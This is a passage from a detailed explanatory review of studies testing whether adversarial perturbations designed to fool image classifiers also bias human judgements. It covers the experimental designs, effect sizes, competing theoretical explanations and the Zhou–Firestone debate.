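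Each person completed 104 trials, all asking about the same class or, in Experiment 4, the same pair of classes. Eight trials were attention checks with an obvious answer, such as showing an unperturbed dog next to a cat and asking which was more cat-like. The session ended after one wrong answer to a check in Experiments 2 and 3, and after two in Experiment 4. The researchers excluded anyone whose session ended this way, so the results describe fairly attentive participants.

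### Three ways to pair the images

In Experiment 2, both versions come from a photograph that shows the class in question. For a photograph of a cat, one perturbation raises the networks' probability of "cat", the other lowers it, and participants say which version is more cat-like. This is a natural question about two pictures of a cat. The weakness is that a perturbation might raise the probability of "cat" by sharpening the animal's outline, or lower it by blurring it. People would then choose the sharper picture, and the result would show only that a clear cat looks more like a cat than a blurry one.

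In Experiment 3, people choose which of two versions of a photograph, such as one of an omelette, looks more like a cat. One version has a perturbation towards "cat", and the other has the same perturbation flipped left to right. This is a stricter control than the upside-down perturbations in the brief display, because the left and right sides of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. But the same marks can be easier to see on one background than on another, so people might pick the version that looks more distorted. In a separate control experiment, people saw the unflipped perturbations as more distorting than the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues nevertheless report that the choices in Experiment 3 did not depend on how distorted the images looked.

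Experiment 4 deals with both problems. Each photograph has two versions, perturbed towards different classes such as "cat" and "truck". In alternating blocks of trials, people choose which version is more cat-like or which is more truck-like. If the truck version is sharper or more distorted, people may prefer it whatever the question, but that preference cancels out across the two questions, as it did in the false condition of the brief display. The rate at which people choose the version that matches the question can rise above half only if their preference changes with the question.

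Hidden detail may explain some of the errors in the brief display, but it can't produce such a change either. The researchers also removed an imbalance between the targets. In the dog-and-bottle condition, for example, the networks have 120 classes for dogs but only 7 for bottles, so for each image the attack used 7 dog classes chosen at random.

Experiment 4 is therefore the strongest of the three, but its class pairs limit what it can establish. Each pair sets an animal against an object: cat and truck, dog and bottle, sheep and chair, and elephant and clock. In a recorded talk, *Adversarial examples for humans*, Elsayed (2021) described an early version with 100 online participants that paired "cat" with "dog". It gave only slight evidence of a bias, which he called "not very reliable". When the same study compared the cat perturbation with a flipped copy, the bias was clear at every ε,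 including 2. Elsayed suggested that the cat-and-dog comparison was harder because the two animals share features.

The early study had 100 participants, so it could easily have missed a weak effect. Still, the published results are compatible with a fairly coarse influence. Perturbations towards animals may contain something like fur or rounded outlines, and those towards objects something like straight edges. People could then answer correctly about cats and trucks without being sensitive to what distinguishes a cat from a dog or a sheep. An experiment that paired animals with other animals and had as many participants as the published ones would show how specific the influence is.

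### How large the bias was

In all three experiments, people were biased towards the version that the networks favoured. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four values of ε.

| Experiment | Versions compared (example) | Participants | Choices in the networks' direction | Correlation with a network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cat made more cat-like or less cat-like | 389 | 53–55% | 0.13 |
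| 3 | Omelette perturbed towards "cat", or with that perturbation flipped | 396 | 55–57% | 0.29 |
| 4 | Omelette perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% | 0.18 |

Each experiment had four groups of about 90 to 101 people, one for each target class or pair of classes. All twelve groups showed a reliable bias. The bias differed in size between classes and grew with ε. In Experiments 3 and 4, it also grew faster for some classes than for others.

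At ε = 2, participants in Experiment 4 chose the targeted version 52% of the time. Judging from their test statistics, the rate was almost the same in Experiments 2 and 3. If the average across all four values of ε in Experiment 4 is about 56%, the three larger values average a little over 57%. The rate at ε = 16 is probably higher than that, since the bias grows with ε. The same calculation for Experiment 2 gives an average of just under 55% for the three larger values.

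People also seem to have differed in how strongly the perturbations influenced them. If everyone had shared the same bias, chance would have given their individual rates over 96 trials a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The published statistics for Experiments 3 and 4 imply a standard deviation of about 10 points, even after allowing for differences between classes. Some participants may have been more sensitive to the perturbations, or may just have paid more attention or understood the question in a more useful way.

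The correlations in the table measure whether the pairs that influenced people most also most influenced a network that was not used to make the perturbations. Values of 0.13 to 0.29 are low, but they probably understate the agreement. Each experiment had about 37,000 answers for 1,536 items, or only about 24 per item, and a rate based on 24 answers has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If the true bias varied between items with a standard deviation of 5 points, even a perfect predictor of that bias would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with the measured rates.

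The correlations may also overstate how similarly people and networks respond to particular pictures. Judging by the number of items, each correlation seems to combine all four values of ε, and a larger ε increases the bias in both people and networks. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the strength of the perturbations rather than from anything particular to a picture. Calculating the correlation separately at each ε would avoid this.

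An average of 52% could come from a slight effect in every pair or a strong effect in a few. For example, 4 pairs in 100 could have a rate of 100% while the other 96 had no effect. Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether the biases of individual pairs in Experiment 4 followed a normal distribution, and for almost all conditions they found no credible evidence that they didn't. This makes the extreme case unlikely, because a pair on which all 24 people agreed would be far outside the rest. The test is less informative about milder cases. If a fifth of the pairs had a rate of 60% and the others had no effect, the average would also be 52%, but noise in the individual rates would make the two groups hard to tell apart.

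The bias remained significant in a test that does not assume normally distributed data. It disappeared when the team shuffled the data, as it should if the original result depended on which image was which. Using their index of visibility, the team also found no sign that the more conspicuous perturbations were responsible for the bias.

### What a rate of 52% means

In Experiment 4 at ε = 2, a network that had no part in making the perturbations chose the targeted version 85.3% of the time, compared with 52% for people. Percentages are awkward to compare this way because both start from a chance level of 50%. Psychologists often convert them to a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how far a signal shifts a person's impression relative to the random noise in that impression. Suppose each image produces a noisy impression of how cat-like it is, and the person chooses the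 image with the higher value. The difference between two equally noisy impressions has √2 times the noise of one, so

P(targeted version) = Φ(d′ / √2), and therefore d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. A rate of 52% gives a d′ of about 0.07, and 85.3% gives about 1.5. By this measure, the perturbations influenced the network about twenty times as strongly as they influenced people. At the larger values of ε, a human rate of 57% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25.

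The comparison is only approximate because d′ is based on the assumption that answers are noisy. A person may answer the same pair differently on different occasions, but a network normally gives the same answer every time, so its 85.3% reflects differences between pairs instead.

Inattention could explain part of the gap, because people who are not looking at the images choose at random. Veerabadran and colleagues call this a minor factor, and the arithmetic supports this. Even if participants had chosen at random on half of all trials, their rate on the other half would have been 54%, with a d′ of about 0.14.

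An effect this small can't be detected in any one participant. The statistical analysis treats ε as varying within each person, so every participant saw all four values. An even split of the 96 trials would give 24 answers at each value, and guessing alone would then produce a standard deviation of 10.2 percentage points across participants. In Experiment 4, the average bias at ε = 2 was 0.18 times the standard deviation across participants. With an even split, that would be about 1.8 points, which is close to the reported 2.

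Someone who guesses on 24 trials chooses the targeted version 12 times on average, and usually between 10 and 14 times. A rate of 52% raises that average to 12.5, a difference too small to detect in one person's answers. Together, the 389 people gave about 9,300 answers. At 52%, about 4,850 of those are for the targeted version, compared with about 4,670 expected from guessing. The excess is nearly four times its standard error. The reported test statistic is slightly lower, at 3.45, which suggests that the unrounded rate was nearer 51.8%.

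In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another member of the team, showed the audience a pair of images at ε = 2 and asked for a show of hands on which was more cat-like. He estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the image perturbed towards "cat", a split of 60 to 40. He puts the average bias in the experiments at 2 to 3%, so the effect was much larger than a typical pair would produce. Luck, the choice of pair, or people seeing how others voted could explain the difference.

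### Objections to the task

Veerabadran and colleagues call it "seemingly nonsensical" to ask which of two omelettes looks more like a cat. One participant may look for pointed shapes, another may look for something like fur, and a third may just guess. These differences mostly add noise, which pulls the rate towards 50%, and they can't explain why the same people's preference shifts when the question changes from cats to trucks. The effect doesn't depend on the question being odd either, since participants in Experiment 2 still showed a bias when asked about real cats, dogs, birds and bottles, although it was the smallest of the three.

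A more serious concern is that participants knew the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's answers on the same task. The instructions told them to use their own perceptual judgement, but some may have looked for faint patterns that could mislead a computer. At ε = 16 such patterns are often visible, so a participant could notice a furry-looking patch in the background and reason that a machine would call it a cat. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of the apparent agreement between people and networks to similar educated guessing.

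At ε = 2, participants have much less to reason about. Redgrave and Czajka's participants did poorly at detecting perturbations of that size in single images, though it may be easier with two versions side by side. Participants also can't work out which version targets "cat" just from knowing about the machine, so anyone who chooses it more often than chance must have got some information from the picture. It is unclear whether the picture looked slightly more cat-like to them or whether they worked out what the answer should be. Repeating Experiment 4 without mentioning a machine would help to distinguish these explanations.

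People's descriptions of the task also suggest that they didn't rely on deliberate reasoning. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically said their choices felt arbitrary. Elsayed and Mozer point to earlier research in which people's choices depended on perceptual signals too weak for them to feel confident about, or even to be aware of.

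One objection to forced-choice tasks is that, if people feel they are guessing, the task may reveal an influence that is absent from ordinary judgements. Outside a laboratory, people don't have to choose which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, and most would presumably answer "neither" if given the option.

Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, defend this kind of task. They argue that much of what people perceive is partial or something they cannot report, whereas researchers can read a machine's output directly. Comparisons that rely on people's descriptions can therefore make people and machines look more different than they are. Their example is distorted voice commands that a speech-recognition system understood. No listener in earlier work could transcribe the commands, and the researchers concluded that people heard them as noise. Lepori and Firestone ran five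 experiments, each with 100 people, using easier tests on clips made with the same method. Listeners could tell a clip from the same clip played backwards, supply the last word of a familiar phrase, and answer simple sums.

Their argument justifies using forced choice to find out whether human vision responds to a perturbation at all. It does less to show that the response affects what people think they see. The distorted commands also began as real speech, and someone who answers a sum spoken in one has understood it. A 2-point preference between two omelette images is much weaker evidence of understanding. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people what a single perturbed image showed, people made few errors even at ε = 16. Both images in a pair contain the same evidence for the original class, so the paired task cannot show whether the perturbation still influences how people judge a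 single image or whether the visual system discards it.

### Repetitions and later work

No other group appears to have published a replication of Experiments 2 to 4. The closest is the original team's version of Experiment 4 with perturbations from other networks, which again found a small bias in the expected direction. The 2020 pilot study, also a partial repetition, found a clear result for flipped perturbations and an unclear one for cats and dogs. *Comparing human and machine visual perception* (Veerabadran, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, includes the 2023 study as a chapter. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) changed only the picture credits and references of the 2023 paper. The participants' answers are public, so other researchers can at least check the analysis.

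Three later studies address related questions, but none repeats the paired comparison. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses images on the boundaries between a network's classes to reveal and manipulate differences in how people perceive them. These images are already ambiguous, so an influence on people's answers is less surprising than it would be for a clear photograph.

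*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a stronger effect than Veerabadran and colleagues found. Three members of the research group looked at perturbed CIFAR-10 images without a time limit, and some of the images fooled them. The images are only 32 pixels square, so the original class is often hard to make out even before an attack. One comment after the study was that the attack made an image confusing, for instance by blurring part of the object into the background. The attack may therefore have worked at least partly by hiding detail, an explanation the paired comparisons were designed to rule out.

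Reznik and colleagues give a reason not to infer much agreement between people and networks from a small bias in people's choices. They used an image generator to create pictures that two adversarially trained networks labeled differently, such as one that the first network classified as a lion and the second as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit. Each network predicted individual choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the other participants' majority answer predicted them at least 85% of the time.

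The average of about 50% follows from the design, since whenever two networks disagree and a person must choose one of their answers, exactly one network predicts the choice correctly. But none of the four networks did noticeably better than the others, which the design did not guarantee. Seventeen other networks, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These pictures were made to expose disagreement, so they do not represent photographs in general. But they show that people can agree with one another about images on which networks predict human choices poorly, even though some of what influences networks also influences people slightly.

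## Why a perturbation made for a network carries over to people

Experiments 2 to 4 ruled out some uninteresting reasons for the bias, such as a general preference for sharper pictures. They don't explain why a pattern computed from a network's gradients should influence a person at all. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, which make different predictions:

- Shared statistics: people and networks both respond to regularities in natural images that involve many pixels at once, such as the way short edges line up along an animal's back. Perturbations should then carry over from any network that has learned these regularities, whatever its design, and should favour the class they target.
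- Similar architecture: some networks process images roughly as the visual cortex does, and so have some of the same weaknesses. Perturbations from more brain-like networks should then affect people more.
- Crude visible cues: the perturbation adds something simple, such as an orange tint or extra edges, that happens to fit the targeted class. The effect should then disappear when the other answers fit the cue equally well.
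- Educated guessing: people notice something odd and work out which answer the experimenters probably have in mind. The effect should then require visible changes and depend heavily on the answers offered.

The explanations overlap, since an extra edge along a cat's ear, for example, is both a visible cue and part of the statistics of natural images. Veerabadran and colleagues favour the explanation based on shared statistics. They call these statistics "higher-order" because they go beyond the brightness of single pixels and simple correlations between pairs of pixels. Their explanation builds on an older idea about why perturbations carry over from one network to another.

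### Real but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations work because they contain real evidence for the wrong class. Networks are trained to be accurate, so a network will use any pattern that helps predict the label. A faint texture that no person would mention is as useful to the network as the shape of the ears if it predicts "cat" equally well. A small change to the image can reverse some of these patterns. An attack makes such a change, and the network then gives the answer that the altered pattern would usually support in an ordinary photograph.

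They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted perturbation δ:

average of [lowest value of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A fragile feature, which Ilyas and colleagues call "non-robust", passes the first test but fails the second. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.3, and an attacker can lower it by 1 in any image. The attack lowers the average to −0.7, so the feature now points to the wrong class more strongly than it used to point to the right one.

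To test whether such features exist, the researchers perturbed each training image towards a target class and then relabelled it as that class. For example, a picture of a dog perturbed towards "cat" had the label "cat", although anyone would still see a dog. They trained new networks on these images, then tested the networks on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
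|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class for each original class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most convincing. If every dog is relabelled "cat", a network that relied on the visible content of the training images would consistently learn the wrong answer and do worse than guessing on the test. The networks must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary photographs.

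Perturbations may transfer because two networks trained on similar photographs probably learn many of the same fragile features, so a perturbation that reverses those features affects both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The better a design learned from them, the more often perturbations from the original network fooled ordinary networks of that design. This result supports the explanation, though five designs is a small sample.

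One objection is that the perturbations may also have strengthened some robust features of the target class. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random condition. It does not explain the last row well, because the robust features there mostly favour the wrong class. Goh also showed that the definition of a fragile feature is too broad, because it includes mixtures of a robust feature and useless noise. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that networks trained on the relabelled images could not have done so well if the perturbations contained only such mixtures.

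Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a new network cannot learn to classify from them. Some perturbations therefore exploit quirks of one network, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Their theory does not explain all adversarial perturbations, but Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer, because the perturbations without real features are the ones that failed to transfer.

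A shared weakness need not come from a useful feature, though. Networks with similar designs and training methods might just make the same mistakes. The LessWrong essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives transfer as a reason to doubt that adversarial errors are just accidents of training, because different hastily written programs would be unlikely to have the same bug. One reader questioned this, since people who solve the same programming puzzles often do write the same bug.

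Ilyas and colleagues tested only networks and describe fragile features as incomprehensible to humans, so extending their theory to people takes a further step. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which disputes the theory, also describes the features as noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that human eyesight may not be sharp enough to detect them, or that people may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. If these descriptions are literally true, perturbations should have no effect on people.

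But under the formal definition, a feature is fragile if a small change can reverse it, whether or not anyone can see or describe the feature. Human vision could therefore respond weakly to a fragile feature that a network relies on heavily. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives a reason to expect this for some features. It distinguishes small patterns that look meaningless but are entangled with meaningful ones from patterns that are artefacts of a dataset. If human vision has learned the meaningful patterns, a perturbation that uses the entangled ones might affect people. One that uses an artefact of ImageNet probably affects only systems trained on ImageNet.

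A brain-imaging study by Han and colleagues, which Veerabadran and colleagues cite, adds a little support. It found that the early visual cortex represents adversarial perturbations differently from random noise. A difference can influence a choice only if the brain registers it, but this one may be lost at a later stage. Kim and colleagues have argued that the visual pathway may filter out the signal in perturbations.

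### Errors close to every image

A different argument starts from the fact that classifiers make mistakes on noisy pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that if a network misclassifies even a few randomly corrupted versions of a photograph, it must also misclassify some image very close to the original.

The reason is geometric. Treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and add random noise to it many times. In thousands of dimensions, almost all the noisy versions lie at about the same distance from the original, on the surface of a sphere. Suppose a flat boundary separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Most of the surface of such a sphere lies close to its equator, whichever way the equator runs, so a boundary that cuts off even 1% of the surface must pass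 very near the centre. The distance from the photograph to the nearest error is

distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), μ is the error rate on the noisy versions, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy version is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. An attacker can search for the short route, which random noise almost never finds.

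Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that this formula was close to correct for most of their test images. A network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy versions of one panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found an error at 0.189.

The argument has four premises: the noise and the perturbation leave the correct label unchanged, the error rate is above zero, the image has many dimensions, and the boundary is roughly flat. The boundary doesn't need to be flat if the perturbation is added to a noisy image instead of a clean one. In that case, if the error rate is below half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the noisy images lie no farther from an error than the distance calculated for a flat boundary, whatever the boundary's actual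 shape.

A network with very high accuracy can still have this problem. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. The network made no errors on 10 million test points, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so there were errors that random testing had missed.

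Veerabadran and colleagues apply the argument to people too, since people also make mistakes. This extension is harder to defend than it seems. Suppose someone misnames one in a million noisy versions of a clear photograph, with σ = 0.1 and an image of 256 by 256 pixels. The theorem then implies that at least half of the noisy versions are within a distance of 0.48 of a version that the person gets wrong. That distance averages about a quarter of one brightness level per pixel, and Guo and colleagues found that people could not detect changes twice that size.

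It's hard to believe that such a change would make people misname a typical picture. A better explanation is that many rare human errors are slips, such as a lapse of attention or a wrong button press. The theorem doesn't cover slips, because it applies to a fixed set of images that a classifier always gets wrong.

Even if people make errors on images close to every image, there is no particular reason for a perturbation made for a network to produce one of those errors. Two random directions in a space of 196,608 dimensions are almost perpendicular. If the direction that fools the network were unrelated to the direction that fools a person, a perturbation would typically move the image only about 0.2% of the perturbation's length in the direction that fools the person. Veerabadran and colleagues also note that people may inevitably have adversarial examples of their own, but nothing guarantees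 that these are the same as the network's.

The argument from noise can therefore explain why small perturbations are enough to fool a network, but not why they transfer to people. Fragile features could supply the shared direction. Ilyas and colleagues also found evidence that the number of dimensions is not the whole explanation. They rebuilt a training set so that its images contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on it in the ordinary way. The new network was much more robust than one trained on the original images, although the images had the same number of pixels.

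This is compatible with Ford and colleagues' finding that adversarial training also reduces errors on noisy images. A network that relies less on fragile features may make fewer of these errors, which would move its decision boundary further from each image.

### Brain-like design and the role of edges

The design of convolutional networks is partly based on research on the visual system. These networks apply small filters to neighbouring pixels and build up more complex patterns layer by layer, much as early visual areas feed later ones. The bias might depend on this similarity. To test this, Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a self-attention network, a design from language processing. A self-attention network cuts the image into patches and connects every patch with every other, unlike the local connections in the visual cortex. They trained both networks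 on the same data, and the two reached almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%).

In a repeat of Experiment 4 with perturbations from each network, people chose the targeted version 51.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 52.5% for the self-attention network. Both rates were reliably above half, but the difference between them was not quite significant (p = 0.062).

Experiment 5 compared the two directly. It showed 396 participants pairs of images made from the same photograph. Both images in a pair were perturbed towards the same class at ε = 16, but each perturbation was made using a different network. When participants were asked which image looked more like that class, such as a cat, they chose the self-attention version about 60 to 63% of the time (95% confidence interval).

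The convolutional perturbations had no more influence in the first comparison and clearly less in the second, whereas they should have had more if brain-like design were the main reason for the bias. This is good evidence against explanations that depend on local filters or other features specific to convolutional networks. It is weaker evidence against architectural similarity in general, because the researchers compared only one network of each kind, and both process images through many layers.

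Experiment 5 is less informative about what makes a picture look like a cat. Based on the separate rates of 51.5% and 52.5%, a direct comparison should favour the self-attention network by about one percentage point, but the actual preference was ten times as large. Stronger perturbations could explain part of the gap, since Experiment 5 used only the largest ε from Experiments 2 to 4. But people may also have preferred the version with more visible structure, whatever the question was. Unlike Experiment 4, Experiment 5 could not cancel out that preference, because both versions targeted the same class. The team checked for differences in brightness and contrast and found no credible evidence of any.

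The self-attention perturbations looked more structured, with marks that tended to follow the edges of objects in the photograph. Using an automatic edge detector, the researchers confirmed that these perturbations contained more edges. Across 415 pairs, people's preference for one version also correlated with how much stronger its edges were (r = 0.16, 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.25). The difference in edge strength therefore accounts for less than 3% of the variation in preferences between pairs. Noise in the measured preferences probably lowers this figure, but edges still seem to be only part of the explanation.

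Veerabadran and colleagues connect the edges with shape. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the self-attention network relied on shape slightly more than the convolutional one (46.9% against 41.7%). People also rely heavily on shape, which fits their preference, but with only two networks compared, some other difference between them could have caused it.

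A network can resemble the brain in what it has learned rather than how it is built. Yuan and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques, then used it to alter images towards another category. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, people and monkeys responded as the network predicted. But the alterations were easy to see, so people could have made an educated guess.

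The case for shared statistics thus rests largely on ruling out the alternatives. Experiment 3 adds one positive clue. People preferred a perturbation to its mirror image, which contains the same patterns, so how the patterns fit the photograph matters. A more direct test would vary the networks' training images. If shared statistics explain the bias, perturbations from a network of the same design trained on very unusual images should affect people less. This comparison cannot test that because both networks learned from the same data.

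### The dispute over guessing

The best-known argument about guessing began with abstract patterns that Anh Nguyen and colleagues evolved in 2015. A network confidently labelled the patterns as familiar things, such as a "bagel" or a "pinwheel", but the researchers wrote that such images could be "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". To test this, Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine had named the patterns and asked them to guess its answers. In the first experiment, people chose between the machine's label and a random label from another pattern. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

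People might pick the machine's label from superficial cues, matching a yellow blob to "bagel" because bagels are roughly that colour. In a second experiment, Zhou and Firestone therefore paired the machine's first choice with its second choice, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". Most people still favoured the first choice, and they concluded that people could appreciate deeper features in the images. They also offered all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer and another said what the image was, with similar results.

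For most experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues objected that this treats someone who agrees on 2 of 48 images the same as someone who agrees on all 48. With 48 labels, the method would count about 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing. They used the public data to calculate how often people agreed on average:

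| Task | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static: match one of eight to a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits: nine answers | 16.0% | 11.1% |
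| Photographs with a small altered patch: two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surfaces: two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

When people chose among 48 labels, they agreed with the machine nearly five times as often as expected by chance, but they still disagreed with it about 90% of the time. Much of the agreement came from a few images, such as a pattern labelled "chainlink fence" that looked like a chainlink fence.

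A 2019 blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, raised similar concerns. It found that 81% of participants in the first experiment scored significantly above chance, while the reported figure of 98% included everyone who scored above chance by any amount. It also found that people answered "8" to most of the altered digits, whatever the network had chosen.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were relying on simple cues. One pattern, a fluorescent orange curve that the network labelled a "volcano", was shown with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can contain a similar shape or colour. With competing labels like these, people agreed with the network on ten patterns 28.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing and 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network had been over 99% confident with all 1,000 labels available.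 The patterns seem to have suggested a group of possible objects to people, but not a specific one.

They also made noise-like images with a gradient attack. People agreed with the network's labels for these images only at chance, and agreement was not significantly higher for any single image. Their last experiment used 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People agreed with the networks well above chance when the alternatives were random labels, but slightly below chance when they were competing labels. So patterns that transfer well between networks don't necessarily transfer well to people.

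Firestone reviewed *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* for *eLife*, which published his comments and the replies alongside it. He argued that he and Zhou had wanted to refute the claim that the images were totally unrecognisable, and that above-chance agreement was enough to do so. He compared this to a diet on which 95% of people lose some weight, which is not totally ineffective even if most lose very little. He also objected that Dujmović and colleagues had used their own vision to choose labels that would tempt other people, and pointed out that agreement was still above chance.

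Dujmović and colleagues replied that Nguyen's team had claimed only that unrecognisable images were possible, and that Zhou and Firestone had gone further by writing of "surprisingly universal agreement". Firestone said that he and Zhou already thought people were making educated guesses. Dujmović and colleagues answered that Zhou and Firestone had designed their second experiment to rule out superficial cues, and had concluded from it that people saw something deeper. They accepted the danger in the choice of labels, and said they did not claim that agreement would fall to chance with all 1,000 labels. They also withdrew the phrase "statistically unsound", and asked a separate group of people to select the best and worst patterns, which they had previously done themselves.

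The two sides disagree less about the data than about what it means. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) titled an earlier version of their critique *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*. That claim is too strong if "decipher" means doing better than chance, but reasonable if it means identifying the object the network classifies the image as.

Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to *be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. People can make both judgements, but a classifier has to choose a label and can't answer "a cloud that looks like a dog". Some apparent disagreements between people and networks may therefore arise because they have different answers available. The same distinction applies to the untimed experiments, where people said which omelette looked more like a cat without taking either for a cat.

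### What the dispute means for subtle perturbations

An abstract pattern has no original class, so people asked to label it have little to go on except colour and rough shape. Guessing from these obvious features probably explains most of the agreement on abstract patterns. It is a poor explanation for the bias at ε = 2, because perturbations that small leave an ordinary photograph almost unchanged. They cannot turn an omelette noticeably orange, and both pictures in a pair show the same omelette. Guessing is a better explanation for the bias at ε = 16.

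Zhou and Firestone doubted that their findings would extend to the famous panda picture. They thought people would not see a gibbon in it even in a forced choice, because the changes are too fine for human eyes to detect or for the screen to display. The later results at ε = 2 show that perturbations can influence people without being conspicuous, but they don't settle the panda case, where the changes are even smaller.

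Dujmović and colleagues accept that the brief-display experiment seems to show some human sensitivity to fragile features, but stress that the effect is small. They suggest that the perturbations may contain superficial features that people can use, as some of the abstract patterns do. They also doubt that limited eyesight is the main reason people and networks differ, since networks also make mistakes after changes that people plainly see and ignore, such as an altered colour or an unusual pose.

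Their experiment with competing labels is the most important part of the dispute for subtle perturbations. People can easily tell "cat" from "truck" using simple cues, much as they can tell a pattern's label from a random alternative. Choosing between "cat" and "dog" is more like choosing between competing labels, and the small early study that Elsayed described found only an unreliable bias in that choice, as expected if people rely on crude cues.

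## Stronger effects from perturbations made with adversarially trained networks

Most of the perturbations described so far came from standard networks and barely changed people's answers unless the task was sensitive enough to detect a weak bias. Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks can have much stronger effects. In Gaziv and colleagues' nine-way animal task, they changed most of people's answers, often to one the researchers had chosen in advance, while a standard network's perturbations had almost no effect.

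### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made each image as misleading as a fixed budget allows:

min over θ of average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with the size of δ at most ε

Here θ stands for the weights of the network f, x for a training image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss for the correct label. The limit on δ can apply to the change in each pixel value or to the L2 norm of the whole perturbation.

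Neither the minimum nor the maximum can be found exactly in practice, so training alternates between approximating each. In each round, a short gradient attack perturbs the training images within the budget, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those images. The next round attacks the adjusted network. Gaziv and colleagues used seven attack steps per image for an L2 budget of 3, which is an average change of about 2 levels per pixel value. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the ten steps common in work on CIFAR-10 make each round of training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

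Adversarial training makes fragile features useless to the network. Suppose two directions in image space separate cats from dogs equally well in ordinary photographs, but a typical cat and a typical dog are 10 apart along the first and only 1 apart along the second. Moving the typical cat past the midpoint takes a perturbation of just over 5 in the first direction and just over 0.5 in the second. If training uses perturbations of size up to 3, the attack can reverse the second feature in nearly every training image, so a network that relies on it keeps getting high losses. The first feature stays useful because these perturbations are too small to move a typical cat past the midpoint.

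To make the trained network classify a cat as a dog, an attack has to change features on which cats and dogs differ a lot, such as the shape of the muzzle. People can see these changes, which tend to look like parts of a dog, whereas perturbations from standard networks look more like noise. But people won't necessarily respond to the changes. Some features, such as the colour of the background, can be hard for an attack to reverse even though people don't use them to recognise animals.

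### Changing what people answer

Gaziv and colleagues started with photographs of dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. For each photograph they computed one untargeted perturbation, which lowered the network's probability for the correct category, and eight targeted ones, one for each of the other categories. They did this with a standard ResNet-50 and with three versions that they had adversarially trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

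The 119 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen, and then chose one of nine labelled buttons with no time limit. A few trials showed a blue circle or triangle instead of an animal. The researchers used mistakes on these trials to measure how often each person clicked at random and corrected for it, so their percentages are estimates for attentive viewers.

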